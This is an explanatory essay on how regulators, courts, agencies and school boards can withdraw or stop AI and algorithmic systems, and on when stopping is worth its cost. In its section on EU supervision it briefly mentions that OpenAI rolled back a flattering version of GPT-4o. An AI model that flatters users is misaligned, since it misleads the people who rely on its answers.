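The EU AI Act's strictest duties concern high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's text of Article 20, a provider that has reason to think such a system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and, where applicable, tell the deployers. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use.

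Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules were due to start. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The listed fields include education and employment, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The EU AI Act applies the same dates to the provider's duty to correct or recall a system.

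High-risk systems already in use when the rules start will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private company can keep an unchanged system outside the high-risk rules indefinitely. The exemption spares companies an expensive review of software that may work well. It also gives them a reason to avoid major repairs, since a significant repair would bring the whole system under the new rules.

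National regulators, called *market surveillance authorities*, already have enforcement powers. The EU AI Act's *Article 79*, which has applied since 2 August 2026, sets out these steps:

1. If an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company or agency responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.
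3. If the response is inadequate, the authority itself restricts, prohibits, withdraws or recalls the system provisionally.
4. Other EU countries and the Commission have three months to object, or 30 days if the case involves a prohibited practice.

Fifteen working days is fast compared with the more than two years that Arkansas's home-care recipients waited for a general ruling. But the 15 days start only once the authority has found a breach, and Article 79 sets no deadline for the evaluation that comes first. The article also doesn't require a fallback, which a benefits agency would need.

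At present an authority can mainly look for breaches of the Act's prohibitions and transparency rules. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and from 2 December 2026 they also cover AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. An unfair system for scoring job applicants usually breaks neither set of rules, so until December 2027 its victims would have to rely on older laws, such as discrimination and data protection law.

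*Article 82* is an exception to the need for a breach, allowing an authority to act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or other public interests. The authority can require measures to remove the danger, but this power will have little practical use until the high-risk rules apply. *Article 83* covers paperwork, such as a missing registration or safety mark. If the provider doesn't fix the problem, the authority can have even a harmless system withdrawn or recalled.

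### Models, chatbots and complaints

The Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 93 allows it to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Act allows it to fine a provider that refuses.

The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and can make the provider's promises binding. OpenAI made a promise to test better after it rolled back the flattering version of GPT-4o, but nobody outside the company could enforce it. A similar promise could become enforceable under Article 93 if it addressed a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. A model's habit of flattering people probably would not qualify.

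The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most products whose maker also built the underlying model, which would normally include ChatGPT. The office also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. A national authority generally still supervises a hiring program that another company builds on an OpenAI model.

The AI Office can order a withdrawal or recall only after sending the company its preliminary findings and notifying the national authority. If the company disobeys, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or worldwide turnover. The office must also publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments, so outsiders would learn more about such a case than companies usually disclose about their own reversals.

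People affected by an AI system can complain but can't force an outcome. The Commission's text of *Recital 170* extends the right to complain to anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act, so the job applicant could complain without being a customer. Authorities must take complaints into account under *Article 85*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, but the complainant has no right to a withdrawal. The AI Office must tell a national authority within four months whether it will act on that authority's request, but the Omnibus sets no such deadline for replying to an individual.

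The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) serves businesses that build products on these models. A clinic that had built a booking program on one could use the channel, but the clinic's patients couldn't.

### The US government's rule for its own AI

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which tells federal agencies how to manage AI. OMB calls a use *high-impact* if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to things such as education, housing and jobs. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum safeguards for these uses, including testing before launch, impact assessments, continued monitoring and human oversight. If a high-impact use lacks them, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the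 AI functionality".

The trigger is simpler than the European one, since nobody has to show that the AI has harmed anyone. A missing impact assessment is enough. But the agency itself decides whether its use complies, and it has several ways to keep a system running:

- **Waiver.** The agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if it would make people less safe overall or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB and publish a summary where the law allows.
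- **Reclassification.** The agency can decide that the AI is not a principal basis for the decision and so not high-impact.
- **Pilot.** Small, temporary trials are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

Waivers are reasonable for systems such as those that warn of dangerous infections, because switching one off over a late document could lead to deaths. Reclassification is easier to abuse. When the deadline passed on 3 April 2026, FedScoop, a government technology news site, asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some, including NASA and the Department of Labor, had met the requirements. Others had reclassified uses or were still finishing the work, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline entirely.

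FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that in August the federal personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the stricter "high-impact" category. Yet under OMB's memorandum, AI is presumed to be high-impact if it is a principal basis for pre-employment screening. The two documents can be reconciled if a human really makes the decision and the score is a minor aid. But if busy staff nearly always follow the score, it in effect determines the outcome, and leaving the system out of the high-impact category would remove safeguards that applicants need.

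Under the memorandum, people affected by a high-impact use should have access to human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and agencies must accept public feedback "where appropriate". An appeal can change one person's result, but nobody outside government gets a right to have the system stopped.

The rule rests on both statute and the president's authority over agencies. When the previous administration introduced a similar rule, a commenter doubted that the Office of Management and Budget could make agencies stop using AI. OMB (2024) replied that the AI in Government Act supported the requirement. A later administration could still rewrite the memorandum without a vote in Congress.

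OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also requires agencies to list a retired AI use in one more public annual inventory, after which they may leave it out. A researcher counting withdrawals would have to compare old inventories year by year.

### Orders against American companies

No general federal law lets a regulator withdraw a company's AI system because it is risky. When the White House announced an executive order and an industry accord on AI in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

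The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, whether or not they involve AI. In December 2023 it announced a settlement that banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security. The FTC said the company's system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and had done so more often in stores in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The order also required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them.

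Rite Aid had already stopped using the system in 2020, so the ban only prevented the company from starting again without going through the regulator. It has little effect now, since Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025.

Orders to delete models go further than bans because they remove part of the algorithmic imprint. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, delete facial recognition models developed with users' photos. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models built on data the company had collected from children without proper consent. A company that deleted only the data would still have the model, and with it most of the benefit. But deleting a model doesn't reverse decisions already made with it, and the FTC acted in both cases because of how the company obtained or kept the data, not how well the model worked.

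People can report a company to the FTC, but they can't make it investigate, and they can't sue under the FTC Act themselves. The FTC can also cancel its own orders, as it did in December 2025 with a 2024 order that had stopped the company Rytr from selling an AI tool for writing customer reviews.

State laws on the most powerful AI models rely on disclosure and fines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, which the public can also report. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. In both states the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, but neither law creates a specific power to order a model withdrawn. New York's legislature originally voted to prohibit the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm,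 but later amendments removed that clause.

A state can also sue under more general laws. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made a break-in by the company's AI agents foreseeable. Whether such a case leads to withdrawal depends mainly on the remedy. A fine would leave the models in use, but an *injunction*, a court order to do something or stop doing it, could restrict them.

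### The Dutch fraud-detection ruling

Two of the collections of cancelled systems include SyRI (System Risk Indication), a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. It combined government records on subjects such as work, tax, housing and debts, and flagged people for possible fraud investigation. A coalition of civil-society organisations sued the state in 2018, and the District Court of The Hague ruled in its favour on 5 February 2020.

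The court relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may intrude on private life to prevent fraud, but the court required a fair balance between that benefit and the intrusion. The SyRI legislation failed this test mainly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The state had not disclosed the risk model or the indicators it used, partly to stop people from adapting their behaviour to avoid detection. People whose data SyRI processed were not automatically told, so they could hardly contest a result.

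The judges also worried about discrimination, because the authorities had used SyRI only in poorer neighbourhoods. Without access to the model, the court could not tell whether the state had dealt with that risk. Secrecy therefore counted against the state, although it usually makes an algorithm harder to challenge. The claimants did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly accused a particular person, because the court was judging the legislation behind the system.

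The court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal. The ruling ended SyRI about two years after the lawsuit began, but it did not outlaw fraud detection by algorithm. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on data sharing between public bodies, which opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI". As in Arkansas, politicians could still create a legal basis for a similar system after a court had removed the original one.

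### Voluntary standards for switching off

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, contains some of the most practical official advice on ending a system's use, but following it is voluntary. It recommends that organisations have procedures for decommissioning AI systems safely and decide in advance who is responsible for deactivating one that doesn't perform as intended. If the risks are unacceptable, the organisation should safely stop developing or using the system until it can manage them.

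In its companion playbook, NIST suggests that a decommissioning plan consider users' concerns, other systems that depend on the one being withdrawn, records that investigators may need later, and the move to a replacement. This covers much of what went wrong in Arkansas. But NIST can't penalise an organisation that ignores the advice. Each organisation also sets its own level of acceptable risk, so a company that tolerates a high error rate could follow the framework and keep its system running.

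### What an elected board can do

| Who can act | What triggers action | Time limit | What affected people can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU market surveillance authority | A breach of the AI Act, or danger from a compliant high-risk system | 15 working days after finding a breach | Complain |
| EU AI Office, for chatbots and large platforms | A breach of the AI Act | A reasonable period set by the office | Complain |
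| European Commission, for general-purpose models | A breach of the model rules or a serious systemic risk | None fixed | No dedicated complaints channel |
| US federal agency | Missing safeguards in a high-impact use | 3 April 2026 for existing uses | Appeal their own result, give feedback |
| FTC | An unfair or deceptive practice | None | Report the company |
| Dutch court | A violation of human rights | None | Sue, often through an organisation |
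| Elected school board | A majority of votes | None | Speak at hearings, vote |

San Francisco's board could withdraw its school assignment system because parents were unhappy and the system had missed its goals. The board didn't need to prove that anyone had broken a rule, that the algorithm had caused the segregation, or that a particular child had suffered. It could also consider complaints that no statute mentions, such as the strain of visiting a dozen schools.

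The same freedom allows a board to do nothing. No law required San Francisco's board to respond to its staff's 2016 analysis of segregation within 15 working days, or at all. A board also answers to voters, which helps when dissatisfaction is widespread, but a small group that a system treats badly may never win a majority. Courts are more useful to such a group if it has a strong legal claim. The seven Arkansans who sued could not have outvoted a legislature that wanted to control the cost of home care, but they could win in court.

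### San Francisco's complaints as legal claims

San Francisco's assignment system might not count as AI. OMB's memorandum excludes systems whose behaviour is "defined only by human-defined rules". Deferred acceptance, the procedure the district has used since 2019, fits that description because it follows fixed steps and does not learn from data. The memorandum also applies only to federal agencies, so it does not bind the school district.

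The European definition is less clear. It requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, which deferred acceptance does only in a very loose sense. But the Omnibus's list of AI types for certifying inspection bodies includes systems "based on search and optimisation". That phrase might describe the program that drew the proposed school zones better than it describes the one that assigns children.

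If the assignment system did count as AI, it would probably be high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assigning people to schools. But an existing public system would have until August 2030 to comply, unless its operator changed the design significantly after the rules took effect. San Francisco plans to replace its system in 2028, so even this slow redesign would finish before that deadline.

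Even if the rules applied immediately, it would be hard to show that the system breached them by failing to integrate schools. A regulator could use Article 82 if it found that the system endangered fundamental rights, but it would have to separate the system's effect from that of segregated neighbourhoods and parents' choices, which researchers have struggled to do with years of data. If the regulator ordered the district to remove the danger, a neighbourhood guarantee might not satisfy the order.

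American discrimination law would be little help to parents. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the US Supreme Court ruled that private people can sue under the federal ban on racial discrimination in publicly funded programmes only if the discrimination was intentional. San Francisco adopted its policy to reduce segregation, so parents would struggle to prove that it intended to discriminate.

Parents' complaints about secrecy have a better legal parallel in the SyRI case, where the Hague court objected to a system that outsiders could not check. San Francisco's description of its algorithm was vague until 2018. But the district published its priorities, and parents knew that a computer was assigning their children to schools. A court that followed the SyRI reasoning might therefore order the district to explain the procedure more fully without ending it.

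The strongest legal claim might have been that the software didn't match its design. Parents could reasonably expect a strategy-proof procedure, but the code the district ran until 2018 could put a family at a disadvantage for submitting a short list. Europe's rules for high-risk AI will require accurate technical documentation, so an inspector could find this kind of fault by comparing the documents with the program. The remedy would probably be to fix the system, for example by switching to deferred acceptance, as the district did for its own reasons.

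The complaint that the process was exhausting and unpredictable gives no obvious legal grounds for ordering the system withdrawn. A lottery can be lawful, accurate and well documented and still leave a family waiting until March to learn where their child will go to school. AI law would not cover the problem of late applications either, because the district could enforce the same deadline with paper forms.

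## Theory: when stopping is worth its cost, and who decides

A school board that can end a system without proving a breach of law still has to choose when to end it. Waiting for the replacement prolongs the old system's harm, while stopping at once puts people through two changes, first to a fallback and later to the replacement.

### A rule for stopping now or waiting

The operator should stop now if

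(H − F) × T > C

- **H** is the harm the old system does in a year, minus any good it does.
- **F** is the same figure for the fallback.
- **T** is the number of years until the replacement is ready.
- **C** is the extra cost of switching twice instead of once, such as training staff and disrupting people's plans a second time.

H, F and C have to be in the same unit and cover everyone affected, which is hard to achieve in practice.

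In a hypothetical example, the old system does 10 units of harm a year, the fallback does 8, and switching twice does an extra 12 in total. Stopping prevents 2 units of harm a year, so it breaks even after six years. An operator that expects the replacement in three years should keep the old system, because stopping would prevent 6 units of harm but add 12. If the operator expects to wait ten years, it should stop, because that would prevent 20.

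The rule depends on the difference between the two systems, so a terrible system isn't worth stopping early if the fallback is just as bad. Small changes in either system can move the break-even point a lot. If the operator improves the fallback so that it does 4 units of harm instead of 8, the break-even point falls from six years to two. If the operator instead repairs the old system so that it does 9 units instead of 10, the break-even point rises from six years to twelve.

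The rule also assumes that the replacement arrives on the same date whether or not the old system is stopped first. San Francisco's board might have moved faster with no system in place, but it might also have chosen a worse plan.

### How optimistic timetables bias the choice

When San Francisco's board voted in 2018, the staff's estimates of build time implied a wait of less than three years. The district later announced start dates two to four years away, and on the present timetable the wait will be almost ten years.

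With the invented numbers, an operator that believed each of these forecasts would have kept the old system every time, because none reached six years. Yet ten years is long enough to justify stopping at the outset. Each decision looks sensible because the operator counts only the years still to come, and under each new forecast there are few of them.

An operator can correct for this by using the average of the possible waits instead of the planned one. If it thinks three years and ten years are equally likely, the average is six and a half, which is just long enough to justify stopping. It should also give the long wait more weight each time it misses a date.

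None of this shows that San Francisco should have stopped using its assignment system in 2018. The obvious fallback was to send each child to a neighbourhood school, and staff did not expect that to be clearly better. If the fallback is no better than the old system, even a ten-year wait for a replacement doesn't justify stopping.

### Whose harm the operator counts

An operator that pays for the switch itself, while other people suffer the harm, may not count the two equally. If it gives the public's harm a weight of w, it breaks even at

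T = C ÷ [w × (H − F)]

If the operator gives the public's losses half weight, the invented example breaks even at twelve years instead of six. An operator facing a ten-year wait would then keep a system that it should stop. This applies only if the operator bears the switching cost. If the public also bears the switching cost, the operator discounts both sides equally and the break-even point stays at six years.

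In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can push an organisation to improve. They can leave (*exit*), so that it loses customers or members, or they can stay and complain (*voice*), so that it learns what is wrong. Exit can also weaken voice. In state schools, one of Hirschman's examples, the parents who would fight hardest for improvement may be the first to move their children to private schools.

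San Francisco's parents could vote against board members or move their children to private or charter schools, which reduced the district's funding. The board's vice-president cited such departures before the October 2026 vote, so the departures influenced the debate.

But exit requires school fees or a move, and voice requires time, English and often citizenship. San Francisco Public Press interviewed an undocumented mother who couldn't vote and had no computer. The district can therefore give nearly full weight to harm to one family and very little to harm to another, even though both have the same formal right to complain.

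Exit and voice explain the board's action in 2018 better than they explain the delay that followed. More pressure from parents would not have made those parents agree on a replacement, nor would it have produced a map with enough seats in each neighbourhood.

People subject to an AI system they didn't choose often can neither leave it nor complain about it. A job applicant can avoid an employer's scoring software only by giving up the job, and she can't complain about software she doesn't know exists. The employer can cancel its contract, but it may be content with a program that saves staff time, even if it unfairly rejects some good candidates. If the employer gives the harm to applicants one-tenth of its true weight, stopping in the invented example breaks even only after sixty years, so in practice the employer would never stop.

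Notice and a right of appeal would give such people some voice. A lawsuit can do more, as it did in Arkansas, because a court can make the operator stop regardless of how much weight the operator gives them.

### Why public programmes are hard to end

Even an operator that counts harm fairly may find it hard to stop. In 1976 the political scientist Eugene Bardach called ending a public policy "exceedingly difficult", and thought governments rarely try and more rarely succeed. Birchall's *Termination Theory and National Climate Change Mitigation Programs* reports Bardach's view that policies end more often with a bang, when a long political struggle leads to a single decision, than with a whimper, after a long decline in resources.

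DeLeon (1977), in *A theory of termination in the policy process*, added that ending a programme is emotionally unpleasant as well as politically difficult. In a 1978 version of the theory, deLeon listed six obstacles, which Birchall summarises:

1. People dislike discovering that the thinking behind a policy was wrong.
2. Governments design institutions to outlast changes in power.
3. A programme can adopt new goals when the old ones lapse, as the March of Dimes turned to other diseases after the polio vaccine.
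4. People with a stake in the programme form coalitions to defend it.
5. Legal procedures cause delay.
6. Ending a programme writes off past spending, and its replacement is expensive to start.

The fourth and sixth fit San Francisco best. Many parents wanted to keep citywide choice, and the replacement needed maps, software and programmes to be moved. The first fits badly because the district's own staff published much of the evidence against the system.

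US government agencies end more often than early research suggested. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 federal agencies created from 1946 onwards and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. That is 59%, although the article prints 62%. Agencies were more likely to end when their political opponents gained power. Herbert Kaufman had reported in 1976 that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended, which supported the claim that governments rarely end anything, but he compared agencies at two dates fifty years apart and so missed any that had started and ended in between.

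This finding corrects the claim about organisations more than the claim about their work. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it lost its name, location and function, even if its staff and some of its duties continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, for instance, it gave the remaining duties to a new board. *The Dynamics of Policy Change* argues, against termination theory in general, that most endings are successions, in which one policy replaces another. San Francisco must still assign children to schools if it ends citywide choice, so a theory of how programmes end leaves out much of the district's problem, which was to agree on a replacement.

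The programmes that governments end also aren't necessarily the most harmful ones. DeLeon (1982), in *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*, gave three reasons for ending a programme (cost, inefficiency and ideology) and judged ideology the most important. Birchall tested this on two New Zealand carbon-reduction programmes that a new government cancelled after the 2008 election, and concluded that ideology was the main reason, though cost and inefficiency may have played some part. The evidence comes from interviews with the people who designed and managed the programmes, who had some reason to blame politics rather than performance.

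A financially struggling operator may keep a wasteful system because it can't afford to leave it. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis model politicians who end an agency only after learning about it. The model predicts that if ending the agency is expensive, they are least likely to do so when money is short. San Francisco fits this prediction, since the district stopped work on its zones in 2025 while making deep budget cuts.

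A more recent test suggests that public inattention preserves policies at least as well as organised defence does. *How long do policy changes matter*, an economist's summary of his own research, covers more than 800 policies that US states put to close referendums since 1900. Policies that barely passed and policies that barely failed should be similar in most other ways, so a later difference between them is probably due to the vote. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. The study found no sign that policies gain support with time. The best-fitting explanation was that public attention fades after the vote.

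A state law can stay in force without anyone working on it, while software needs maintenance and a school district has to run its system again every January. The study also measures whether a policy is in force, but a board can pass a policy and never carry it out, as happened with San Francisco's zone plan. Still, if fading attention is the main cause, a fixed date for deciding whether to renew a system would help more than further criticism, because it would bring the question back after most people had forgotten it.

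### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that a technology is easy to change only while society knows too little about its harms to justify changing it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then, people have built other things around the technology.

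In the stopping rule, H is uncertain early on and C is high later. Collingridge's remedy was to keep C low from the start by keeping several options available, preferring many small units to a few large ones, and avoiding large fixed costs when decision-makers don't know how expensive a mistake would be to correct. This can raise running costs, because large, standardised systems are often cheaper to run. For San Francisco, it might have meant keeping the attendance areas in step with the number of seats, so that neighbourhood assignment was always available. The district instead let some areas hold more children than their schools could take, and it now has to redraw them all.

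Genus and Stirling object that Collingridge wanted affected people to take part in decisions but didn't explain who counts as affected or how they would gain influence over more powerful groups. A system that is easy to change can therefore stay the same if its operator gives little weight to the people it harms.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares Collingridge's dilemma with several decades of experience, mostly of environmental and safety risks. It finds the tension real but less disabling than the starkest form of the dilemma suggests. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road and then made them cleaner, which they could do partly because they understood how the pollution caused harm even when the technology was new. Nuclear power was Collingridge's clearest example of the dilemma, but the article counts it as a success because operators built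 in several layers of precaution. It concedes that a few decades without many deaths may not prove that rare disasters are under control.

The article finds that a technology is harder to control when its harm depends on how people respond to it, or when it is too loosely defined for a rule to target. The article puts AI in the second group. A law aimed at "AI" can cover harmless programs and miss dangerous ones.

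San Francisco's experience supports only half of the dilemma. Controlling the system did become slow, but ignorance was not the main obstacle at the start. The district had learned much of what it needed to know from the previous assignment system before anyone depended on the new one.

### The value of keeping options open

The stopping rule treats the operator's estimates as fixed, but the operator may learn more while waiting. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why this matters when a choice is irreversible. If a government develops wild land and later learns that the land was precious, it can't restore it, whereas if it waits, it can still develop the land later. A calculation that leaves out this difference undervalues waiting. Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount *quasi-option value*.

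Suppose, in another invented example, that an operator can permanently replace its old system. The replacement is equally likely to be 10 units better or 6 units worse. Switching now is worth 2 units on average (half of 10 minus half of 6). If the operator first runs a trial that reveals which, it will switch only if the replacement is better, which is worth 5 units on average (half of 10 plus half of zero). The quasi-option value is the difference, 3 units. The operator should run the trial if it would lose less than that by waiting.

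The usual objection to delay is that people may learn nothing from it. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that waiting has no benefit if more information can't resolve the uncertainty. When San Francisco's staff drew zones, they discovered the shortage of nearby seats, which was worth knowing before launch. But they learned little about school assignment during the months lost to the pandemic and the payroll system.

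Waiting can also be the irreversible choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, extended the argument to a polluted lake whose fish may be gone for good if the government fails to act. If the government controls the pollution now and later finds that the lake was never in danger, it can allow pollution again. The value of flexibility favours acting early in this case, so the correction can support either acting or waiting.

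Stopping an algorithm can be easier or harder to reverse than leaving it in use. An operator that switches a system off but keeps the software, data and trained staff can restart it. Harm from leaving it in use can be permanent, since a child can't repeat her kindergarten year at a different school and a disabled person can't recover a month of missed care. This difference favours a pause. If the operator deletes the system and dismisses the people who understood it, stopping is the harder choice to reverse.

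Fisher and Hanemann assume that information arrives whichever choice the government makes. That often isn't true of an algorithm. An operator that switches a system off no longer sees how it performs, and may learn how families or users respond to a replacement only by launching it. A small live trial can then be worth more than waiting or stopping completely.

### The case against stopping on demand

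Letting public anger decide would fix the problem of an indifferent operator, but it could also lead the operator to stop when stopping increases total harm. Suppose the old system does 10 units of harm a year, 6 to a vocal group and 4 to a quiet one. The fallback reduces the vocal group's harm to 3 but raises the quiet group's to 8. Total harm rises from 10 to 11, so the operator shouldn't stop, however long the replacement takes. If it listens only to the vocal group, it counts a reduction of 3 units a year and stops whenever the wait is longer than four years.

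In San Francisco, children with the CTIP1 preference enrolled in higher-scoring schools than the ones in their neighbourhoods, so their parents had less reason to complain than others. If the board had responded to the complaints of 2018 by switching to neighbourhood schools the next year, it might have pleased many parents but taken that gain away from children whose parents had hardly complained.

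Boston's protest against new school start times is a less clear case of the loudest group winning, because the local NAACP branch also opposed the plan on behalf of poorer households.

The danger of giving in too easily is a reason to investigate complaints before acting on them, but not to leave the investigation to the operator alone. The operator usually supplies all four numbers in the stopping rule, and one that wants to keep its system can make the harm look small, the fallback bad, the replacement close and the switch difficult. San Francisco's staff published evidence against their own system, but Arkansas's officials published no figures on who had lost care, so their critics could not have worked out whether stopping was justified.
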